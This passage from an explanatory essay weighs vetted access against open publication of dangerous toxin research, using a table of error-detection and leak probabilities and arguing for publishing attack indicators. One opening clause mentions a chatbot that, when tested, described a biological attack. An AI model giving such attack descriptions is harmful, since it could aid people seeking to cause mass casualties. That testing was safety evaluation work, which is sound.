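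David Relman, who later tested the chatbot that described a biological attack, wrote an editorial to accompany the original toxin papers. He wanted a way to share risky findings with selected people, because he considered publishing everything and classifying everything both poor choices. But he warned that withholding data protects only temporarily, and would endanger research if done "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently".

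The main objection is that a small group of readers can miss an error that outsiders would catch. Suppose each expert who reads the full material has an independent 10% chance of noticing a serious mistake and, as in the earlier example, a 1% chance of leaking the material.

| Experts with access | Chance that someone finds the mistake | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
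| 50 | 99% | 39% |

The chance of finding the mistake more than doubles when the number of experts rises from five to 20. Adding another 30 helps much less but more than doubles the risk of a leak. Experts in a closed circle often have similar training and assumptions, so five of them may catch fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

Publishing the harmless parts of the method avoids much of this trade-off. Hundreds of specialists can then check for mistakes without increasing the risk that the dangerous part leaks, and those who find a likely mistake can ask someone with full access to investigate. This works only if the people with access have to respond. The journal's editors sent Johnson's letter to the California health department, which chose not to reply.

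Vetted access suits researchers better than defenders. A few good laboratories can find out whether a toxin is dangerous, but any hospital or company might be an attacker's next target, and nobody can vet them all. Security companies can protect their customers without revealing the details, but a small organisation without such a company has to rely on public information. Once the urgent private warnings have gone out, there is therefore a strong case for publishing the indicators of an attack as well.
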